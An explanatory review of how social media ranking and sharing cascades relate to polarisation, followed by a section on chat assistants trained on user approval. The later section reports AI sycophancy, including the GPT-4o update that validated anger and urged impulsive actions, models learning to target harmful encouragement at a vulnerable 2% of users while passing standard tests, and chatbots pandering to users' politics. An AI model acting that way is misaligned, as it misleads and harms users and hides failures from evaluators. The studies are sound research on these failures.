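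### Seeing the same thing from several friends

In the independent cascade model, a person has a probability β of sharing an item each time they see it. After seeing it c times, the probability that they have shared it is 1 − (1 − β)^c. If β is 2%, three exposures give a 5.9% chance of sharing.

*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) distinguishes this benefit of extra trials from social reinforcement, where each exposure is more likely to succeed as more contacts take part. Spread that depends on reinforcement is called complex contagion. For example, if the first exposure has a 2% chance of success and the next two have 6% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 13.4%.

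Reinforcement occurs for at least some behaviour. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) describes a nationwide randomised field experiment in which people with several active contacts adopted a behaviour more often than independent cascade models predict. It also cites research that found people invited to join Facebook were more likely to do so if they had contacts there from several separate social circles. But not all information spreads this way, and joining a website is a bigger step than reposting a video.

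Under the display rules that Xia and colleagues found, Twitter users rarely saw the same tweet twice, but they could still see many tweets on the same theme. An activist who has watched march videos from five friends may share a sixth more readily, and the sixth video's score will include the influence of the other five. This would inflate the scores of tweets on whatever topic a close-knit group was posting about that week. The sixth video might do worse in today's For You feed, where many viewers are strangers to those friends and X filters out posts that people have already seen.

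### From sharing to opinions

Even a perfect measure of sharing would not show how a post affects people's opinions. Some researchers have combined cascade models with models of opinion change, but their results depend heavily on how they assume people respond.

In Tu and Neumann's model, a person who sees a post may ignore it, react without sharing it, or react and share it. Everyone who reacts changes their opinion, which is a number from 0 to 1. Polarising content raises opinions of 0.5 or above by 0.1 and lowers those below 0.5 by 0.1, without taking any past 0 or 1. People also shift their expressed opinions towards those of their contacts.

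The largest increase in polarisation that Tu and Neumann highlight, 59%, is about the most these rules can produce. Tu and Neumann draw starting opinions uniformly at random from the scale, so the average squared distance from the middle is 0.083. If every user reacts, it rises to 0.133, an increase of 59%. Averaging with contacts reduces both figures in the same proportion. The model therefore assumes the size and direction of each change of opinion, and the cascade determines only how many people change their minds. Cascades also started easily in sparse networks, because a user with only one contact always reacted when that contact shared the post. Content first shared by randomly chosen users had little effect.

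*Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) assumes that posts have no slant of their own. Viewers move towards the opinion of whoever shared the post, never away from it, while staying partly attached to their original view. When the researchers applied the model to 6,083 cascades among 26,321 Twitter users after the 2015 Nepal earthquake, polarisation barely changed. These users reshared an average of 1.6% of the posts they saw, and most reshared almost nothing.

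The researchers calculated what they call the real changes in opinion by applying the model's own updating rule to the recorded order of retweets, without asking users what they thought. The model's predictions closely matched these calculated changes, which shows only that some of the model's simplifications introduce little error.

Biondi and colleagues also simulated much heavier sharing, with a 50% chance of resharing, on three small networks. When everyone was equally open to influence, cascades increased polarisation compared with a standard model without them. Well-connected users saw posts before many others had shared them, so they met few opposing views and kept pulling others towards their own. Cascades often reduced polarisation when the researchers made well-connected users easier to influence.

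So cascades can raise polarisation, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how people respond to what they see. The experiments that changed people's feeds and then surveyed them are much better evidence on that question.

### A check that would work

A platform could test directly whether its ranker favours posts that one group likes much more than another. It would need to:

1. Log every display, including who saw the post, where it appeared and how they reacted.
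2. Fill a small share of slots, perhaps one in a hundred, with randomly chosen posts.
3. Use only those random displays to estimate each post's sharing rate in each group.
4. Compare posts with the same average rate, and test whether those with a larger gap between the groups score higher or get more exposure in the ordinary feed.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. One shares a rally video 10% of the time and a flood warning 4% of the time, and the other shares them 0.1% and 3% of the time. The average share rate is 5.05% for the video and 3.5% for the warning. A ranker that ranks the video above the warning may do so only because the video's average is higher.

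A better comparison is with a dog photo that both groups share 5.05% of the time. If the feed ranks by sharing alone and only posts with a predicted rate above 8% get in, the first group will see the rally video and nobody will see the dog photo. If the cutoff is 3%, both groups will see the photo and only one will see the video. A gap between groups therefore helps a post when the cutoff is high. X picks 50 posts from a few thousand candidates, so its cutoff is probably high. Comparing average scores across all viewers would miss this effect, because the video and the photo have the same average. The test should compare how many people see each post, or its score in the group most likely to share it.

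A thousand random displays per group would be plenty to detect the gap for the rally video, which would get about 100 shares in one group and one in the other. They would not be enough for the flood warning, whose gap of one percentage point would be smaller than the margin of error of about 1.6 points. Posts with no real gap would also show one of about 0.7 points on average by chance, so the analysis would have to allow for this or pool similar posts.

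As with the climate tweets, a gap in sharing would not show whether the rally video repelled the second group or just didn't interest it. The platform could find out by showing the post at random and checking how often the second group hid it, blocked its author or reported it. Those reactions are rare, so measuring them would take far more displays.

*A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (2026) describes a planned trial with some of these features on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. The trial would randomly assign each of about 9,000 expected users of a news feed to one of three ranking rules. One rule ranks posts by their number of interactions. The other two use interactions per display, with light or heavy smoothing so that a few early reactions don't count too much. Each rule would run in three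 separate "worlds" with different users, so the researchers can see how much results under the same rule vary by chance. They plan to estimate each post's appeal from a separate feed that shows the newest posts first.

The design is well suited to measuring the exposure loop. But its main outcomes don't compare political groups, so it won't show whether ranking by interactions per display favours one-sided posts.

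### Ranking by what both sides like

Bridging-based ranking would put the flood warning ahead of the rally video because it rewards posts that are valued by groups that usually disagree. One simple version multiplies the groups' approval rates. The warning scores 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.0012 and the video 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001, so the warning's score is twelve times as high even though its average approval rate is lower.

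X already uses a form of bridging in Community Notes, formerly called Birdwatch, to choose among notes that users write to correct posts or add context. *Birdwatch* (2022) explains the method. An algorithm uses past ratings to place raters and notes on a spectrum of opinion, without sorting people into fixed camps, then selects notes that people across the spectrum rate as helpful. In survey data, it was better than a method without bridging at selecting notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful.

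*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial of related ideas in ordinary feeds. It used a browser extension to give 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Across all five alternatives, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party.

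| Alternative feed | What it did | Significant fall in polarisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | Yes, by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Showed posts that defied expectations about each party | No |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | No |
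| Add News | Added news from credible, politically varied sources | Yes, by 0.044 standard deviations |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but the trial was too small to show that any one feed worked better than another. Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to bridging as usually defined, and its estimate was not statistically significant. It relied on a language model to predict what average Republicans and Democrats would like. None of the feeds used records of what each side had actually approved, so the trial provides little evidence about how a system like Community Notes would work if applied to a whole feed.

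Use of the platforms changed only slightly. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy between the groups or support for partisan violence. The trial didn't test what would happen if a platform itself adopted such a feed. The researchers plausibly expect larger effects in that case, because the extension could not change phone apps and gave people no reason to post differently.

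An experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* also gave qualified support to bridging, which in some cases increased agreement between liberals and conservatives compared with other ways of ranking posts. This result is about agreement, so it concerns polarisation of opinions rather than dislike of the other side.

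In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging improved the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. If one side dislikes nearly everything written about abortion, even the fairest article on it may rank below a recipe. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues suggest accounting for the topic, for example by comparing articles on abortion with each other.

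Two groups can also agree on something that harms a third. *Bridging Systems* (2023) gives the example of a prejudice shared by people on the left and right. It warns that people could use fake accounts to imitate support from the other side, and that better ranking will not remove causes of division such as violence or economic inequality. Bridging may also benefit some groups more than others. It would probably have reduced the reach of the Alberta march video, for example, and movements often depend on rallying people who already agree.

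### Who can get the data

Platforms have the necessary logs and can randomise what they show. Outsiders can collect some of the same information through browser extensions. Piccardi and colleagues showed that these extensions can also rerank people's feeds on X without the company's help. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items displayed to their participants and 84 million reactions. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it plans to anonymise the data and release it publicly.

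That release could support a version of the check. The extension captured the top 30 to 50 items that each platform served, so their order could stand in for the ranker's hidden scores. But the recorded displays average about 21,000 per participant and are spread over a huge number of posts, so few posts will have reached a thousand participants from each party. Researchers would have to compare kinds of post, such as rally videos and flood warnings, instead of individual posts.

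Outsiders have the most control on Bluesky, where whoever runs a feed can log and randomise which posts it shows. Members of Stray's team are building tools for prosocial feeds there. However, a test of the gap between political groups would need enough users from both, and its results might not apply to X or Facebook.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, if they need it to study systemic risks there. They apply through a national regulator, and the company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Researchers would need this route to get logs of who saw what, because those logs are not public. Article 40 does not require a company to show posts at random, so for data from randomly shown posts, researchers would have to rely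 on experiments the company had chosen to run.

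## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Premise 6 extends the case against engagement training from feeds to chat assistants. The main worry is that assistants will agree with each user, not that they will spread hostility.

### How approval becomes a reward

Companies have usually trained assistants on the judgments of paid annotators. An annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, following written guidelines. The company then trains a reward model to predict these choices, and the model can score any number of new replies.

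Each user sees one reply, in their own conversation. They may tap a thumb or a heart, but they usually do nothing, and they have no guidelines to follow. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, mention that a developer could also reward replies that keep a conversation going or bring the user back the next day. They chose Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They warn that retention itself is much harder to predict from a single reply.

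This kind of training can change a model quickly. Han and colleagues had the model write four replies to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest score. Suppose a model agrees with the user's opinion in 20% of its replies, and the reward always ranks an agreeing reply above a disagreeing one. For 59% of prompts, at least one of the four replies will agree (1 − 0.8⁴), so 59% of the training examples will agree with the user. If the next version matched those examples, another round would raise the figure to 97%. Real training is slower, because developers combine several rewards and penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point.

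OpenAI and Meta have both documented their use of signals of user approval. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first account of the update it withdrew that April, says the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in teaching its models. Neither company's documents establish how much weight, if any, it gives these signals in the assistants it offers in late 2026.

### One reader per reply

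A cascade needs people who can pass an item on. A reply in a private chat has one reader and no sharing network, so its popularity can only be zero or one. The exposure loop can't operate, because a lucky early rating can't bring the same reply more readers.

The closest match to virality is approval per reply, the proportion of replies of a given kind that users approve of. In Meta's test, about 0.1% of the standard model's replies received a Love reaction, compared with 0.128% for the version with the most weight on the reward for Love reactions. This is a 28% increase, or 28 more Love reactions per 100,000 replies. The selection loop can still operate at these low rates, because a kind of reply that earns more approval can become more common in the next version of the model.

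Approval rates, like virality, need a correction for how active people are. Suppose 1% of users give a heart to 5% of the replies they read, and everyone else gives one to 0.05%. The overall rate is again about 0.1%, but half the hearts come from that 1% of users. Unless the developer corrects for this, the reward model will learn as much about pleasing that small group as about pleasing everyone else.

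### Pooled and personalised rewards

A hypothetical example shows when rewarding approval would favour one-sided answers. Two groups of equal size ask an assistant about a disputed policy, and it can write a balanced reply or one that favours either side.

| Reply | Side A approves | Side B approves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours side A | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Favours side B | 20% | 90% | 55% |
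| Balanced | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the assistant must give everyone the same answer, a reward pooled over sides A and B favours a balanced answer, which gets 70% average approval, against 55% for a one-sided answer. If it can fit the answer to the user, each side gets the reply that favours it, and average approval rises to 90%. This happens even if nobody dislikes balanced answers, as long as people like agreement more.

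Pooling also protects less against slanted replies when most users are on one side. If 75% of users belonged to side A, the reply that favours A would average 72.5% approval and beat the balanced one. Everyone would then get the same slant, which might shift opinion towards A without moving the two groups apart.

The same arithmetic applies when the assistant has only a hint about the user. If q is the probability that the user is on side A, the reply that favours A wins when

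90q + 20(1 − q) > 70

which means when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. A neutral question leaves q at 50%, so balance wins. If the user includes a phrase that is three times as common on side A, q rises to 75% and the slanted reply wins.

A developer can pool everyone's ratings into one reward model and still produce personalised answers. Meta's reward model read up to ten turns of a conversation before predicting whether the user would react, so it could learn that different people like different things. Memory adds cues from earlier conversations, so an assistant may already have good evidence of the user's politics even when a question is neutrally worded. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

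Paid annotators are harder to please with tailored replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn what works on annotators on average. The exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves and reveal something about their views.

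### The GPT-4o update and Meta's hearts

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

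OpenAI believed that the thumbs reward and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

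That trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just added to the training. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will do well on a test that counts them.

The episode is good evidence that approval can push a widely used assistant towards agreement, but OpenAI did not report any effect on political opinions. OpenAI also wrote in its first account that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference." That is a sensible reason to personalise an assistant, but personalisation also leads towards the part of the example where slanted answers win.

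Meta's experiment isolates the effect of the reward better, because Han and colleagues compared versions that differed only in the weight given to Love reactions. The main change was in tone, with replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The version with a small weight received 9.7% more Love reactions, but its helpfulness score fell by 4%. With the larger weight, the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

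The model also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart as a conversation ends, and the proportion of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version said it turn after turn. Here engagement training reinforced a harmless way to get a reaction, so it doesn't always favour the most divisive one.

The Love reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, which is more worrying for political questions. People's own ratings can have the same weakness. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an assistant instructed either to promote it or to debunk it. Participants rated the promoting assistant as more informative and more collaborative than the debunking one.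 Telling the assistant to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracies, so a separate rule about truth can offset some of what training on approval would reward.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on user approval alone. Language models played the users and gave thumbs up or down. In one set of conversations, users asked about political topics in ways that hinted at their opinions. The assistant started out fairly sycophantic and learned to agree strongly with the user's position, however extreme.

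In another set, users asked for help with personal problems, and only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, and a developer who looked only at average behaviour would have missed the problem. This is the personalised reward from the invented example, with one group reduced to 2% of users.

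The researchers wrote the simulated users' rules for giving approval, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward such replies. It does show that ordinary training can teach a model to find and exploit the preference where it exists, even if the model has already had safety training. Adding more safety data during training helped little. The models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and developers now have much more experience with this failure.

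### Models tuned to win an audience

People ask assistants to write posts and campaign messages, which can then spread through feeds like any other content. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when a model learns to write for an audience's approval. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, each produced pairs of messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou trained the models on the messages that the majority preferred. In the version shown here, the models also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

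| Messages containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric (campaign messages) | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation (campaign messages) | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation (social media posts) | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. One example gives the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the source article said at least 78. After training, Llama's posts won more approval but contained less disinformation, so approval and disinformation don't have to rise together.

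The campaign messages are more relevant to polarisation. Before training, one message called a candidate a defender of the Constitution. After training, it attacked the "radical progressive left" for assaulting the Constitution. The reward pooled the preferences of 20 simulated people by letting the majority decide each contest, yet populist rhetoric still increased by two or three percentage points. But the results don't separate the simulated people by political side, so they can't show whether pooling over two opposed camps would have restrained the attacks.

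El and Zou checked one of their results with real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. They did not repeat this check for campaign messages or social media posts. The study is better evidence about what assistants might add to feeds than about how they affect the people who chat with them.

### Whether agreement makes people more extreme

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested the effect of political agreement in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, some with one instructed to question it,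 and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

The affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the opposite. People preferred the affirming chatbots and thought they were unbiased, but thought the questioning ones were highly biased. This is a problem for training on approval, because users would reward the chatbot that made them more extreme without noticing its slant.

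The third experiment compared chatbots that gave facts supporting or opposing the participant's view with chatbots that only validated or disagreed, without giving facts. Attitudes changed mainly because of the one-sided facts, however, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. If ratings mostly follow enjoyment, training on them could produce an assistant that compliments people's opinions without supplying the arguments that make those opinions more extreme. The GPT-4o and Meta accounts fit this possibility, since much of what users rewarded was warmth.

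One-sided facts can mislead even a careful person who doesn't know they are one-sided. Suppose someone is 60% sure that a policy works, and an assistant gives three arguments in favour, each 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the policy works than if it doesn't. If the person assumes that the assistant chose its arguments impartially, they should become about 84% sure. If they knew the assistant would find three arguments for whatever they already believed, they should stay at 60%. Batista and Griffiths (2026) examine this problem formally in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, and also found that using AI may heighten confirmation bias in a classic puzzle where people try to discover a hidden rule.

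### Agreeable assistants that bring people together

Rathje, Ye and colleagues instructed their chatbots to be unusually agreeable or disagreeable. A chatbot without such instructions is closer to what most people use, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in those experiments.

Conlon and Schwardmann ran their own, broader experiment with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help, after chatting with a standard assistant, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers defined polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions.

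The standard assistant was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic assistant was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and most of the narrowing disappeared, but the gap was still not significantly wider than among people who had no chat.

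An assistant can take the user's side and still moderate opinions. In a simple example, views lie on a scale from −1 to 1, with one person at 0.9 and another at −0.9, and each moves a tenth of the way towards the answer they read.

| Answers the two people read | New views | Gap (1.8 at first) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 0.81 and −0.81 | 1.62 |
| 0.4 and −0.4 | 0.85 and −0.85 | 1.70 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.91 and −0.91 | 1.82 |

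The tailored answers in the second row reduce the gap, but by less than a common answer would. If two people started at 0.2 and −0.2, tailored answers would widen the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.44. So leaning towards the user could moderate people with extreme views and polarise people with mild ones.

This may reconcile two analyses from March 2026 that seem to contradict each other. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had language models pose as users with different political outlooks and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Although the simulated users never stated their ideology, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. They did this most with the most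 extreme users.

Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, in the Financial Times, compared popular chatbots with tens of thousands of survey responses and found that all the chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports that Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. UnHerd (2026) sharply attacked the method. Both findings could be true if chatbots move towards an extreme user but stop short of that user's position. Neither analysis measured whether real people changed their minds.

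An experiment with real people does support the moderating view. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an assistant to either strengthen or weaken participants' opinions on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made participants less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no evidence that the assistant could make them more confident. This conflicts with what Rathje, Ye and colleagues found for affirming chatbots. The topics may explain some of the difference, because people may learn more from a conversation about housing policy than from one about gun control.

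### Whether users want more agreement

The evidence is mixed on the thought experiment's assumption that people approve of agreement more than balance. Participants in the experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues preferred chatbots that affirmed them to ones that challenged them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

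These results are compatible if people like some agreement but not too much. Training on approval would then increase sycophancy only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to that point. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their standard assistant was about as sycophantic as the average, and that sycophancy had not clearly increased over time.

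That is reassuring about the market as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about personalised assistants. People may differ in how much agreement they prefer, and an average can hide a minority who want much more of it, like the 2% of simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

### Small doses over a long time

Most of these experiments involve one conversation about a topic the researchers chose. Politics comes up less often in ordinary use. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that about a third of British chatbot users had used one to research current affairs or political issues before the July 2024 election. The proportion may well be higher now, but even these users presumably used chatbots mostly for other things.

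Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. These arguments moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. One openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

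The experiment doesn't test premise 6 directly, because the covert chatbot argued against its users, whereas an assistant trained on approval would tend to agree with them. People may accept agreement more easily than opposition, and some use assistants for years. Still, the tenfold difference is a good reason not to extrapolate from short, focused conversations to everyday use.

### Opinions and dislike

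Nearly all this evidence concerns how extreme or certain people's opinions are, which may change without affecting how they feel about their opponents. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive messages from AI could moderate people's attitudes, but had weaker and less consistent effects on the respect they showed political opponents. If an assistant's agreement works the same way in reverse, it could make someone's opinions more extreme without making that person much more hostile.

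Research on personal quarrels gives more cause for concern. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also preferred the sycophantic assistant and trusted it more. Such assistants might also make people colder towards a rival political party, but these experiments dealt with conflicts between individuals, where the user knows the other person and has a relationship to lose.
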